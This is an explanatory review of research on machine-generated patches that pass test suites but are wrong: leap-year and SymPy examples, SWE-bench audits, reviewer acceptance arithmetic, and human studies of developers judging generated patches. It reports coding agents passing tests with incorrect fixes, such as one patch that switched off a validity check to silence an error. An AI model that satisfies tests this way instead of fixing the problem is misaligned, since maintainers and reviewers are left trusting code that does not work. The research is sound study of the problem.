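# Why people approve machine-generated patches that pass the tests but are wrong

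## How a patch can pass every test and still be wrong

A patch is a proposed change to a program's source code. The patches discussed here are meant to fix bugs or security vulnerabilities. In most software projects, a patch goes through two checks before it becomes part of the program. First, the project runs its test suite, a collection of automated tests that each call some part of the code with a chosen input and compare the program's behaviour with an expected result. Then another developer reads the change and approves or rejects it. This step is called code review. On sites such as GitHub, the author submits the patch as a pull request (PR), and a maintainer who accepts it merges the patch into the project's code.

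Researchers have also built software that writes patches, in a field called automated program repair (APR). Classical APR tools search through many small edits for one that makes a failing test pass. Coding agents are newer tools that use a language model to read a bug report, find the relevant files, edit them, run tests and submit the result. Both kinds rely heavily on tests to decide whether a bug is gone, but a test suite checks only the inputs that somebody thought to include.

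### A leap-year bug

Suppose a calendar program has a function `is_leap(year)` whose only line is `return year % 4 == 0`, so it treats every year divisible by four as a leap year. A user complains that the program shows 29 February 1900, a date that never existed, and a developer adds a test for that year. The suite now has three tests, which check that 1900 and 2023 are ordinary years and that 2024 is a leap year. The test for 1900 fails.

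A repair tool proposes adding `and year % 100 != 0`, which excludes every year that 100 divides evenly. All three tests now pass. The patch is still wrong, because the Gregorian calendar makes an exception for century years that 400 divides evenly, and 2000 was therefore a leap year. The correct fix is:

`return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)`

| Year | In the test suite? | Right answer | Original code | Proposed patch | Correct fix |
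|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | yes | ordinary | leap (wrong) | ordinary | ordinary |
| 2023 | yes | ordinary | ordinary | ordinary | ordinary |
| 2024 | yes | leap | leap | leap | leap |
| 2000 | no | leap | leap | ordinary (wrong) | leap |

The original code handled 2000 correctly, so the patch broke something that worked. Over a 400-year cycle, the patch reduces the number of years the function gets wrong from three to one. But if the program handles only dates from 1901 to 2099, the original never gave a wrong answer, and the patched version now rejects the birthday of everyone born on 29 February 2000.

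A much cruder edit, `return year == 2024`, would also pass all three tests, but no reviewer would approve it. The `% 100` version is harder to catch because it implements a real calendar rule and omits only its exception. A reviewer who half remembers the rule may well find it familiar.

Researchers call a patch *plausible* if it passes all available tests. A *correct* patch gives the intended behaviour on all inputs, including untested ones. An *overfitting* patch is plausible but not correct. The term comes from statistics and machine learning, where an overfitted model matches the data used to build it but does badly on new data. Plausibility depends on the test suite, so if a developer adds a test for 2000, the patch above stops being plausible even though its behaviour has not changed. Correctness depends on what the program should do, and for most real bugs nobody has written that down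 as fully as the calendar rule, which is one reason even careful people sometimes mislabel patches.

### Why a search for passing patches turns up wrong ones

GenProg, a much-studied repair tool first described in 2009, is a simple example. It locates the likely fault by comparing which statements run during failing and passing tests. It then makes random edits near that spot, deleting statements or copying in others from elsewhere in the program. It runs the tests on each edited version, keeps and recombines the versions that pass more of them, and stops when one version passes them all or time runs out. The tests are its only information about what the program should do, so if a hundred different edits would pass, GenProg has no basis for choosing the correct one.

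There may be very few correct patches for a repair tool to find. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 33 studies and benchmarks, reports an analysis of two search tools in which wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. In that case, a tool that returns the first passing patch it finds will usually return a wrong one.

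Two groups brought the problem to wide attention in 2015. Qi, Long and colleagues re-examined the published results of three tools in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness of Generate-And-Validate Patch Generation System*. The developers of GenProg had reported fixes for 55 of 105 bugs, but Qi and colleagues found plausible patches for only 18 of them and correct patches for 2. For AE, the figures were 54 reported, 27 plausible and 3 correct. For RSRepair, which was tried on 24 bugs, they were 24 reported, 10 plausible and 2 correct.

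The drop from reported to plausible patches came from faulty test scripts. Some scripts checked only whether the program exited normally, so a "fix" that made the PHP interpreter quit at once counted as a success. The drop from plausible to correct patches came from weak tests. Of the 18 bugs for which GenProg produced plausible patches, 14 had patches that amounted to deleting functionality. Typically, only the failing test exercised a feature, so removing the feature made the failure go away without breaking any other test. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that could only remove functionality. It did as well as the other three tools, producing plausible patches for 27 of the 105 bugs and correct ones for 3.

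In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues collected 998 buggy versions of six small C programs that students had written for an introductory course. Each program had two independent test suites, one written by the instructor from the assignment and one generated by software from a model solution. The researchers gave a repair tool one suite and held the other back to check its patches, a method borrowed from machine learning. The median patch from the repair tool GenProg passed every test in the suite the tool was given and 75% of the held-out tests. Suites that covered more of the required behaviour led to better patches.

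One of their cases resembles the leap-year bug. A student's function for the median of three numbers failed on a few inputs. GenProg's edited version passed all six tests it had, but returned 8 as the median of 6, 2 and 8, where the student's version had correctly returned 6.

People write overfitting patches too. Students in the same course could see how many of the instructor's tests their program passed, but not the tests themselves, and many of their final versions failed held-out tests. Smith and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the students' patches and the tools' patches on this measure. The students were beginners working on programs of about twenty lines, so the comparison is weak evidence about professional developers. Even so, a reviewer can't treat human authorship as proof that a passing patch is right.

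The failure rates from 2015 are out of date because they describe tools that shuffled existing statements at random. A present-day coding agent reads the bug report and can reason about what the program is for. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability* (Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) traced five agents running on 2024 models through 500 repair tasks. The agents shared three core activities: locating the fault, writing the patch, and writing a test that reproduces the problem. They still overfitted, though less on bugs that came with more tests.

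An agent that writes its own tests also has a problem that GenProg did not have. If it misreads the bug report, it may build the same mistake into both the patch and the test. For example, an agent that treats every century year as a common year could write a test that expects 2000 not to be a leap year, and its patch would pass.

### How often tests pass wrong agent patches

Most of the current figures come from SWE-bench and related benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of real bug reports and requests ("issues") from Python projects on GitHub. The agent receives the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and submits a patch. The benchmark then runs tests that the agent has not seen. Some failed before the developers' fix and must now pass (fail-to-pass tests), and others passed before and must still pass (pass-to-pass tests). A patch that passes both groups counts as a solution. SWE-bench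 Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that developers screened for fairness.

One way to find overfitting patches is to write more tests and run the old patches against them. Yu, Cao and colleagues did this for SWE-bench Verified in *SWE-ABS* (2026). They used a language model to write tests for code near each fix that the original tests never reached. Then they had a model produce deliberately wrong patches that still passed, and wrote further tests to reject those. The stronger suites rejected 2,184 (19.78%) of 11,041 previously passing patches from the 30 leading agents. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

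A typical case comes from Django, a web framework. To fix the issue, a patch had to give a database password to another program through an environment variable, which can hold only text. The original test used a password that was already text, so twenty-five patches passed even though they left out the step that converts other values to text.

The one-in-five figure may be too high, because some of the added tests may reject valid patches. Yu and colleagues built their tests with the developers' fix at hand, so a test may require a detail of that fix that the issue never mentions. They went through all 500 tasks by hand and repaired such tests in 53, but some probably remain. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) re-examined 55 of the patches they had counted as wrong, nearly all on the evidence of these tests. They had a language model judge whether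 the issue required what the failing test checked. The model answered yes for 6 patches and no for 32, and most of the others were unclear. No person confirmed these judgments. Even so, part of the 19.78% probably consists of legitimate alternatives to the developers' fix.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues used a stricter rule in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (November 2026). They audited 1,854 distinct passing patches that a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, wrote for tasks in SWE-Gym, a collection built for training agents. They counted a patch as wrong only if two language models both judged it incorrect and an executed counterexample confirmed it. The counterexample had to be an input on which the original code and the reference fix agree but the patch differs, such as the year 2000 for the leap-year patch.

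By this rule, 26.1% of the passing patches were wrong and another 37.3% were undetermined. The wrong patches were spread across 224 of the 432 tasks that had a passing patch.

By design, the rule misses errors that the original code also made. For example, the edit `year % 4 == 0 and year != 1900` passes the three tests but is wrong about 1800. The original code was also wrong about 1800, so the rule would find no counterexample. Zhang and colleagues say their count leaves out incomplete fixes like this one. The count also includes some patches that are not wrong. When two of the researchers examined 15 of the patches counted as wrong, one judged 10 of them incorrect and the other 12. The true share could therefore be above or below 26.1%.

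Tests that a model generates to check patches are no better at catching wrong ones. Wu and colleagues, whose audit also appeared in November 2026, report an experiment on 449 tasks in which patches that passed generated tests were then run against the benchmark's withheld tests. Of the patches that passed the generated tests, 50 of 229 (21.8%) from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 58 of 176 (33.0%) from GPT-4o failed the withheld tests. After the models revised their patches in response to the generated tests, more patches passed those tests, but the shares of these that failed the withheld tests rose to 25.5% and 35.9%. Both models are old by now, but the mechanism does not depend on them.

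Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) reached a lower estimate in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, which studied 877 passing patches from three older agents. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix. When the researchers ran each project's full test suite, 68 patches (7.8%) failed. They then generated inputs to compare each patch with the developers' fix, and 260 patches (29.6%) behaved differently on at least one input. A difference is not necessarily an error, so they inspected 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51.

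From this they estimate that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong. This in effect counts the 51 unsettled patches as correct. If all 51 were wrong, the same calculation would give about 31%.

Half of the 22 wrong patches fixed the reported problem but broke something else, as the leap-year patch does. One was for SymPy, a mathematics library that wrongly raised an error about imaginary coordinates in a certain mode. The agent's patch turned off the check in that mode, which removed the false error but also let through points that did have imaginary coordinates. This is fairly similar to what GenProg did in 2015.

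Other audits count tasks instead of patches, and their percentages are smaller. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of 731 public tasks. The company's agent-assisted review found that low-coverage tests, which let incomplete fixes pass, were the main fault in 4.1% of tasks, while its human reviewers put the figure at 9.4%. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a repaired version of the same benchmark, classifies 34 of the 731 tasks as having insufficient tests. In one of them, the tests covered only the error paths of a new cache, so a lookup function that always returned false would pass. These figures are compatible with the higher ones, because a task's tests can look sound to a reviewer and still pass a wrong patch that nobody had imagined.

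Between about one in ten and one in three passing patches are wrong, depending on the agent, the tests and what counts as an error. None of the samples comes from the strongest agents of late 2026, whose passing patches may be better. Benchmark scores alone can't show whether they are. Dan and colleagues report that the best system now passes on 99.4% of tasks in the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, and when nearly every patch passes, the test results hardly distinguish one patch from another.

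Stricter tests are only a partial remedy because they also reject good patches, so somebody still has to read the patch. The benchmark *SWEPatchTest* runs generated test suites on many patches for the same issue. Wu and colleagues report that its best main configuration could reproduce the original bug on 59.29% of tasks, but it both accepted every sampled correct patch and rejected every sampled wrong one on only 9.21%.

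### The reviewer's share of the error

The false acceptance rate of a check is the share of wrong patches that it accepts. The percentages above instead give the share of wrong patches among those that passed. Suppose an agent proposes 50 wrong patches and 90 correct ones, and the tests reject 40 of the wrong ones and none of the correct ones. The test suite's false acceptance rate is 10 out of 50, or 20%. Of the 100 patches that pass, 10% are wrong.

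The reviewer also has a false acceptance rate, separate from that of the tests. In the same example, a reviewer who reads only passing patches never sees the 40 wrong patches that the tests caught, so the reviewer's rate is the share of the remaining 10 that they approve. Those 10 may well be harder to recognise as wrong than the average wrong patch, because they have already passed the tests.

What a project finally cares about is how much of the approved code is wrong. Let *c* be the share of proposed patches that are correct, where "proposed" means those that reach the reviewer. Let *w* be the acceptance rate of wrong patches and *r* the acceptance rate of correct ones. Out of all the patches, a share (1 − *c*)*w* is wrong and accepted, and a share *cr* is correct and accepted. The share of accepted patches that are wrong is therefore:

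(1 − *c*)*w* / ((1 − *c*)*w* + *cr*)

With hypothetical values of *c* = 0.7, *w* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.9, a reviewer who sees 1,000 patches accepts 150 of the 300 wrong ones and 630 of the 700 correct ones. About 19% of the 780 accepted patches are wrong, compared with 30% without review. Stopping half of the wrong patches therefore reduces the share of accepted patches that are wrong by only about a third.

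The result depends on the quality of the incoming patches as much as on the reviewer. With the same *w* and *r*, the result falls to about 6% if nine patches in ten are correct and rises to about 36% if only half are. If the reviewer accepts wrong patches as often as correct ones, the share of wrong patches is the same after review as before, however many patches they reject.

Shen and colleagues did the equivalent calculation with measured rates for AI reviewers. Claude Opus 5.5, at its high effort setting, accepted 25 of 55 wrong patches and 33 of 35 correct ones, all of which had passed the original SWE-bench tests. At those rates, if 16.7% of incoming patches are wrong, 8.8% of the accepted patches will be wrong. If half of incoming patches are wrong, 32.5% of the accepted ones will be. Both results depend on which patches in the sample were really wrong, which is in doubt.

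Automation bias might push *w* up for a human reviewer. It is the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking, even when available evidence contradicts it. A reviewer of the leap-year patch shows this bias if they know that 2000 was a leap year but see three passing tests next to a tidy suggestion from a tool and approve it without trying 2000. Overacceptance is a broader term for the outcome, where a reviewer approves wrong patches more often than they would if they judged the patches by their actual behaviour. It can also result from an unclear bug report, unfamiliar code or a lack of time, so a high acceptance rate for wrong patches does not by itself show automation bias.

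## The 2014 experiment with better and worse generated patches

*Automatically Generated Patches as Debugging Aids* (Tao, Kim and colleagues, 2014) reports an early controlled experiment on how a poor suggestion affects the person who receives it. Participants were given real bugs to fix, together with either a patch from a repair tool or just the name of the faulty method. They submitted their own fixes and could copy, change or ignore the suggestion. Because they didn't approve or reject patches, the experiment gives no false acceptance rate, but it does test whether people with a poor suggestion end up with worse code than people who have none.

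Experiments of this kind were rare. *Let's Talk With Developers, Not About Developers* (Winter, Nowack and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 260 papers on automated repair and found that only 17 included any study of people. Those 17 were of mixed quality, and one relied on a single developer.

### Participants and tasks

The 95 participants were 44 graduate students in computer science, 28 software engineers from 11 companies, and 23 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. To qualify, the Mechanical Turk workers had to explain how to fix a sample bug, and 20 of the 23 who passed were developers.

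Four of the five bugs came from Rhino, Mozilla's JavaScript interpreter, and one from Apache Commons Math, a mathematics library. Both are written in Java. For each bug, participants received the developers' tests, including those that failed because of the bug, and the description from the original bug report. They also received one of three aids: the name of the buggy method, a "low-quality" patch or a "high-quality" patch. Both patches for each bug passed all the tests.

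Tao and colleagues gave the control group the name of the faulty method, because any patch also reveals where the bug is. If that group had needed to search for the method, a patch might have looked useful merely for pointing to it.

The students worked on site for up to two hours, and each had the same kind of aid for all five bugs. The engineers and crowd workers worked online, and their aid changed from bug to bug. Anyone could skip bugs. The researchers collected 337 submissions and counted one as correct only if it passed the tests and matched the behaviour of the project developers' own fix. Three people judged every submission. They agreed on 283 at first and on 326 after clearing up misunderstandings, and a majority vote settled the other 11.

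### What "quality" meant

The quality labels came from an earlier survey. *Automatic Patch Generation Learned from Human-Written Patches* (Kim, Nam and colleagues, 2013) introduced PAR, a repair tool that applies templates based on common human fixes, such as adding a check for a missing value. Five of the bugs in that study had patches from both PAR and GenProg. For each of these, 17 students and 68 developers saw three anonymous patches, one from each tool and one from the project's developers, and ranked them by how acceptable they would be in code review. Tao and colleagues labelled the better-ranked of each bug's two generated patches high-quality and the other low-quality.

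The bug Rhino-217379 shows how different the two could be. When a JavaScript program replaces text, it can supply a function that works out the replacement. Rhino passes that function the text matched by each pair of parentheses in the search pattern. A loop fetches the matches one at a time, calls the current one `sub`, and adds its text to `args`, the list of values that the function will receive:

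```
args[i+1] = sub.toString();
```

If a pair of parentheses matched nothing, `sub` is null and this line crashes. The high-quality patch replaces that line with:

```
if (sub != null) { args[i+1] = sub.toString(); }
```

The low-quality patch replaces it with:

```
args[parenCount + 1] = new Integer(reImpl.leftContext.length);
```

The high-quality patch skips the missing matches and keeps the rest. The low-quality patch never passes on any matched text. Instead, each pass through the loop runs a copy of the line that follows the loop in the original program, which writes the same number into the same position every time. This patch stops the crash and passes the tests, but the function no longer receives the text it needs. On a scale from 1 (best) to 3 (worst), students gave the high-quality patch an average rank of 1.50 and developers gave it 1.69. The low-quality patch averaged 2.81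 among students and 2.69 among developers.

The labels are much less reliable for other bugs. In Math-280, the program raised an error when `fa * fb >= 0.0`, but it should not do so when the product is exactly zero. The high-quality patch, as Tao and colleagues print it, changes the condition to `fa * fb > 0.0 || fa * fb >= 0.0`. This is equivalent to the original condition, so it is hard to see how the patch could pass a test that the original code failed. Yet the developers in the survey gave it an average rank of 2.00, close to the 1.92 they gave the project's real fix. The low-quality patch got 2.08, only 0.08 away from the high-quality one.

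The students and developers also disagreed about Rhino-114493. The students strongly preferred PAR's patch (1.33 against 2.67), while the developers preferred GenProg's (2.00 against 2.40).

Monperrus (2014), in *A Critical Review of "Automatic Patch Generation Learned from Human-Written Patches"*, objected to the survey on more general grounds. None of the raters worked on the programs being patched. He argued that judging whether a patch is right requires understanding the bug report, the chain of causes behind the failure and the possible side effects of the change, and that someone new to the code can hardly do this in half an hour. He concluded that the raters had mostly judged whether the code "looks good". The Math-280 ranking fits that objection well.

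"High-quality" therefore means the more acceptable-looking of two patches, which need not be correct. *Characterizing Developer Use of Automatically Generated Patches* (Cambronero, Shen and colleagues, 2019) reports that the high-quality patch was correct for only three of the five bugs. One of those three, the patch for Rhino-217379, is debatable because it leaves the position of a missing match unset, while the project's own fix passes JavaScript's `undefined` value there. Tao and colleagues required only that the program not crash at that point.

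Because of this, the experiment can't separate the effect of a wrong patch from the effect of a confusing one. A 2024 experiment is a stronger test of the effect of wrong patches because it showed developers patches already known to be wrong.

### Correct submissions

| Aid | Submissions | Correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method name | 109 | 52 (48%) | 17.3 minutes |
| Low-quality patch | 112 | 37 (33%) | 16.3 minutes |
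| High-quality patch | 116 | 82 (71%) | 14.7 minutes |

High-quality patches raised the share of correct submissions by 23 percentage points compared with the method name alone, while low-quality patches lowered it by 15. The three conditions ranked in the same order among students, engineers and crowd workers.

Some bugs were harder than others and some participants were more skilled, so Tao and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates how each factor changes the odds of a correct submission while holding the others fixed. The odds are the number of correct submissions divided by the number of wrong ones. For the control group, they are 52/57, or about 0.91. An odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's.

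The coefficient for high-quality patches was 1.25, which was clearly significant and corresponds to an odds ratio of e^1.25, or about 3.5. In the raw figures, people were about 1.5 times as likely to be right (71% versus 48%), not 3.5 times, as the odds ratio might suggest.

For low-quality patches, the coefficient was −0.55, an odds ratio of about 0.58, with a p-value of 0.09. If low-quality patches made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 9% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold. The coefficient and p-value imply a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of roughly 0.3 to 1.1, so the data are compatible with both serious harm and no harm.

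Even that may overstate the certainty, because the model has no term for the individual participant. One student could contribute five submissions with the same kind of aid, and these are not independent, since a weak programmer will tend to get several bugs wrong whatever the aid. The experiment gives good evidence that people do better with high-quality patches than with low-quality ones, and weaker evidence that a low-quality patch is worse than no patch.

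A further regression estimated the effect of each aid on each bug separately. The coefficient for low-quality patches was −1.76 on Rhino-217379, the bug shown above, and between −0.39 and 0.12 on the other four. Most of the apparent harm came from this one bug, which participants in the control group had rated the easiest of the five. People who had only the method name did better on it than people with either patch. Tao and colleagues suggest that participants could think of adding a null check by themselves because it is such a common repair. If so, the low-quality patch may have kept some of them from finding a fix they would otherwise have found.

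On Rhino-76683, by contrast, people who received the low-quality patch were right as often as the control group. The patch deleted everything inside a loop, and Tao and colleagues think such a drastic edit may have aroused suspicion. One participant complained that a patch seemed merely to have deleted the block of code. With only one bug of each kind, these explanations are guesses, but they fit the leap-year case in suggesting that a wrong patch is more dangerous if it does not look absurd.

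The difference was largest for the hardest bug, Rhino-192226. Nobody fixed it with the method name or the low-quality patch, while 70% of the submissions made with the high-quality patch were correct. The bug was a missing `if` condition five lines above the crash. A missing condition is hard to spot because no line of code is visibly wrong. The high-quality patch added a condition in the right place, and one participant reported that this cut the debugging time to about 20 minutes.

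This bug accounts for a good part of the overall benefit of high-quality patches. It also can't show any harm from low-quality ones, because the control group was already at zero.

### Time

Low-quality patches did not measurably slow people down. Participants who received one took 16.3 minutes on average, a minute less than the control group. In the regression, which adjusted for bugs and participants, they took about 7% less time (p = 0.56). High-quality patches were associated with about 17% less time, but this was not significant either (p = 0.08). Tao and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people fixed bugs more quickly with high-quality patches, a stronger claim than their test supports.

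The kind of aid explained only 1% of the variation in debugging time, compared with 20% for the type of participant and 16% for the choice of bug. Engineers took less than a third as long as students, after adjusting for the other factors.

With so much variation, the experiment could easily have missed a modest slowdown. The reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval for the effect of low-quality patches that runs from about a quarter less time to almost a fifth more. Timing also stopped when a participant submitted a fix, whether or not it was right. Someone who submitted a wrong fix after 16 minutes did not count as slow, but in a real project somebody would have to come back to the bug.

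*Program Repair* (2022), a later human study with newer repair tools, did find that participants took longer to identify incorrect patches (10.3 minutes on average) than correct ones (7.3 minutes). The two results do not contradict each other, because the later study timed how long people took to judge a patch, whereas Tao and colleagues timed the whole job of producing a fix. A few extra minutes spent judging a bad patch could be hard to detect among the much larger differences in time between bugs and between people.

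### Experience

Of the 95 participants, 72 reported how long they had programmed in Java. Their average was 4.4 years. Tao and colleagues classified those above the average as experts and those below it as novices.

Experts given only the method name got 60% of their submissions right. With high-quality patches they got 76% right, and with low-quality patches 45%, about the same as novices given only the method name (44%). Novices with high-quality patches got 74% right, almost matching the experts.

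Each additional year of Java experience raised the odds of a correct submission by about 13%, but experience did not seem to protect people against bad suggestions. If it had, the gap between the control group and the low-quality group should have been smaller among the experts. Their gap was 15 percentage points, the same as for all participants together.

Statisticians test for this kind of protection with an interaction term, which lets the effect of one factor vary with another. The interaction between aid and years of Java was far from significant for correctness (p = 0.55) and for time (p = 0.82). The interaction between aid and type of participant was not significant for correctness either (p = 0.57). This also undercuts Tao and colleagues' suggestion, based on the raw percentages, that novices benefit more from generated patches.

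The absence of a significant interaction does not prove that experience makes no difference. Detecting an interaction usually requires a much larger sample than detecting a simple effect, and in this experiment even the main effect of low-quality patches was uncertain. The split was also crude, since a person with five years of Java counted as an expert, and it was based on experience with the language, while none of the participants had much experience with the programs they were repairing.

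### Limits of the experiment

Five bugs and ten patches are a small basis for general claims, especially as the results varied so much from bug to bug. Leaving out Rhino-217379 would considerably weaken the case against low-quality patches, and leaving out Rhino-192226 would weaken the case for high-quality ones. Three of the five bugs involved crashes on null values, which a simple check often fixes. The results may differ for bugs that produce wrong results without crashing.

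Most of the submissions also came from students, who made 216 of the 337 and attempted nearly everything. The engineers made 68 submissions of a possible 140, and the crowd workers 53 of 115. If a misleading patch made some of them give up on a bug and leave the code unchanged, those attempts are missing from both the correctness figures and the times.

Tao and colleagues recruited people who did not know the code so that they could separate the effect of a patch from the effect of prior knowledge. This setup is realistic, since developers often have to work on unfamiliar code. But a maintainer who knew what `args` was for in Rhino would probably have noticed at once that the low-quality patch never fills in the matched text. Low-quality patches may well do less harm when the developer knows the code.

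Other features of the experiment could have made the harm look smaller than it would be in ordinary work. To discourage blind copying, Tao and colleagues warned participants that the patches might not fix the bugs, told them there were additional hidden tests, and required them to justify each submission. The researchers believe this worked, since people with patches spent about as long as the control group, while copying would have taken seconds. This evidence is indirect, because a person can study a patch for a quarter of an hour and then submit it unchanged.

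Participants had some sense of which patches were good. In the final survey, they rated high-quality patches as much more helpful than low-quality ones (p = 0.0006). Some also saw the weakness of relying on tests. One person with a low-quality patch worried that it would fail other test cases, and one with a high-quality patch wrote that it would work if the tests were sufficient.

The patches are the most dated part of the experiment. GenProg and PAR had no language model and could not explain their edits, and some of the low-quality patches look odd even to a reader who does not know the program. Present-day coding agents are right more often, and their wrong patches are less likely to contain odd edits such as overwriting the same array position repeatedly. Their mistakes may therefore be harder to notice, but an experiment with patches from 2013 can't measure how much harder.

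## Choosing among several candidate patches

A repair tool that finds one patch that passes the tests can often find several, because tests that miss one wrong patch tend to miss others. *Interactive Patch Filtering as Debugging Aid* (Liang, Ji and colleagues, 2021) collected the patches that 13 repair tools had produced for Defects4J, a standard set of real Java bugs. Together the tools had a correct patch for 76 bugs, compared with 34 for the best single tool. But 36 of those 76 bugs also had wrong patches among the candidates, and another 71 bugs had only wrong ones.

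Showing developers all the candidate patches makes them more likely to see a correct one, but this helps only if they can recognize it.

### Five patches, one of them correct

Cambronero and colleagues recruited 12 doctoral students in computer science at MIT, all with experience in C. Each had to fix two bugs in unfamiliar programs, one in libtiff (a library for image files) and one in the PHP interpreter. The researchers told half of the participants which line contained each bug and gave the other half five patches for each bug, all of which changed that line and passed the tests. Only one of the five was correct, but the researchers told participants only that the patches had passed the tests and might still be wrong. Eight participants had 40 minutes per bug, and the other four had 20 to 25.

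The researchers had expected the patches to help, but they report, without giving figures, that both groups submitted roughly the same number of correct fixes and took nearly the same time. With six people in each group, the experiment could have missed even a large benefit. For example, if 6 of the control group's 12 submissions had been correct, the other group would have needed 12 out of 12 for a statistically significant difference.

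The screen recordings show that seven of the 12 submissions from the group with patches were unchanged supplied patches, one was a supplied patch with a small edit, and four were the participants' own fixes. Few of the participants who used a supplied patch chose the correct one. In five cases, the participant stopped at the first patch that passed the tests. Because all five supplied patches passed, these participants accepted whichever one they tried first.

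The PHP bug shows why the choice was hard. The function `substr_compare` compares part of one string with another, over a length that the caller chooses. A faulty branch shortened that length to whatever was left of the first string. If a caller compared "cde" with "cdefg" over five characters, the function looked at only three and treated the strings as equal. The correct fix is to remove the branch, and the correct patch did this by adding a condition that can never be true:

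`if ((len > s1_len - offset) && !(1))`

One of the wrong patches was:

`if ((len > s1_len - offset) && !((ht == 4)))`

In PHP's source code, `ht` is the number of arguments in the call. This patch fixes the bug for calls with four arguments but not for calls with five. The line doesn't make this clear, and the recordings show one participant searching the whole file for `ht`.

The correct patch, on the other hand, looks like a hack. Participants spent only about 3% of their time on this patch and a similar one that switched off a branch in libtiff, compared with 21% on all the patches for a bug. Cambronero and colleagues think participants avoided patches that seemed unlikely. They were probably steered away from the correct patch by the same suspicion of drastic edits that may have protected people from a wrong one in the 2014 experiment.

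Participants spent most of the remaining time reading the program, its tests and the description of the bug. They needed to understand the code before they could judge the patches, and by then they could almost write a one-line fix themselves. The control group already knew which line to change, so the patches added little.

### Ruling patches out by their behaviour

Liang and colleagues built InPaFer, a tool that helps developers choose among patches. Developers answer yes-or-no questions about how the repaired program should behave, and InPaFer removes the patches that contradict their answers. For example, Math-41 is a bug in a function that calculates the variance of part of an array. The function added up the weights for the whole array instead of just that part. Two wrong patches didn't fix this error and made the function return a variance of zero in the failing test. One possible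 question is whether the line that sets the variance to zero should run in that test, and answering "no" removes both patches.

Liang and colleagues tested InPaFer on 30 computer science students from their own department, using four Defects4J bugs with a limit of 30 minutes per bug. Participants worked without patches, with a plain list of patches, or with the same patches in InPaFer. Ten people tried each bug in each condition, and the table shows how many fixed it.

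| Bug | Candidates | Correct candidates | No patches | Plain list | InPaFer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart-9 | 26 | 4 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Math-41 | 48 | 1 | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| Lang-14 | 8 | 0 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| Lang-22 | 24 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Total (of 40) | | | 24 | 28 | 39 |

The paper's headline figure, a 62.5% increase in bugs repaired, comes from comparing the 39 successes with InPaFer to the 24 without patches. The increase over the plain list was 39.3%. InPaFer users also took 25.3% less time than people without patches and 28.0% less than people with the list, which implies that the plain list saved no time.

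This baseline was weaker than the one in the MIT experiment because people without patches had to find the fault themselves. Nearly all the patches for Chart-9 changed the faulty code, which revealed its location. The plain list's whole advantage came from that bug. On the other three bugs, people fixed 23 of 30 without patches, 19 of 30 with the list and 29 of 30 with InPaFer. The plain list therefore looks no more useful here than it did in the MIT experiment.

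A second study, with 12 students and 8 professional developers, compared InPaFer with a ranked list of suspicious lines. InPaFer users succeeded in 37 of 40 sessions and list users in 27. Again, most of the difference came from Chart-9 (9 successes against 2), where the faulty line ranked 13th. More than half of the participants said they would stop reading such a list if the top three lines were wrong. For the two Lang bugs, where the faulty line ranked first or second, InPaFer users succeeded in 19 of 20 sessions and list users in 17, with no significant difference in time. Much of InPaFer's benefit may therefore come from showing people where to look, and nobody has compared InPaFer users with a control group that knows the exact line.

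Besides shortening the list, the questions seem to have helped participants understand the bug. In 16 of the 40 InPaFer sessions in the first study, participants said that filtering had helped them in this way. One participant had no idea what was wrong at first, but after a few questions could write the fix without using any of the patches. InPaFer also shows how each patch changes the path the program takes through the code, so the study can't separate the effect of the questions from that of this display.

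The four bugs probably suited InPaFer better than most bugs would. On three of them, correct answers to its questions remove all or nearly all of the wrong patches. When Liang and colleagues simulated a user who always answered correctly, InPaFer removed every wrong patch for only 42 of 88 bugs, and it removed none for 21.

### When every candidate is wrong

For the two Lang bugs in the first study, none of the candidate patches was correct. InPaFer users still fixed the bugs in 19 of 20 sessions, compared with 15 for people without patches, and took 13% less time. These results are the basis for the claim that wrong candidates do no significant harm if people have the right tool.

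The effect of the patches differed between the two bugs. The wrong patches for Lang-14 contained part of the correct code, and one participant said he learned from them which method to call. People with the plain list did better than people without patches. For Lang-22, the patches contained meaningless code, and the number of successes fell from ten without patches to five with the plain list and nine with InPaFer. The InPaFer result is encouraging, but with ten people per condition it does not rule out moderate harm, and we can learn little from it about people who review patches without such a tool.

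*Program Repair*, the 2022 comparison of manual and automated repair, reports bleaker results. Its 20 participants were graduate students, some with industry experience. Each had four hours to fix eight Defects4J bugs, for a total of 160 tasks. One group of four worked unaided, another received a list of suspicious lines, and three others each received reports from a different repair tool. Depending on the bug, a report contained a correct patch, only wrong patches, or just a log of failed attempts.

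When the report included a correct patch, 28 of the 31 fixes that people submitted were correct. The share fell to 23% when the report included only wrong patches, compared with 70% for people with the list of suspicious lines. Participants also had to say whether the patch they received was right. They recognised 21 of 23 correct patches but accepted 16 of 21 wrong ones (76%), even though the researchers had warned them that the patches might be wrong.

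The gap between 28 of 31 and 23% exaggerates the effect of the patches, because the bugs also differed in difficulty. All three tools produced a correct patch for Math-5, which all four unaided participants also fixed. The tools produced only wrong patches for Math-73, which two of the four unaided participants fixed. None of the eight people given a wrong patch from the tools SimFix or ACS fixed Math-73, which suggests that the wrong patches still did harm.

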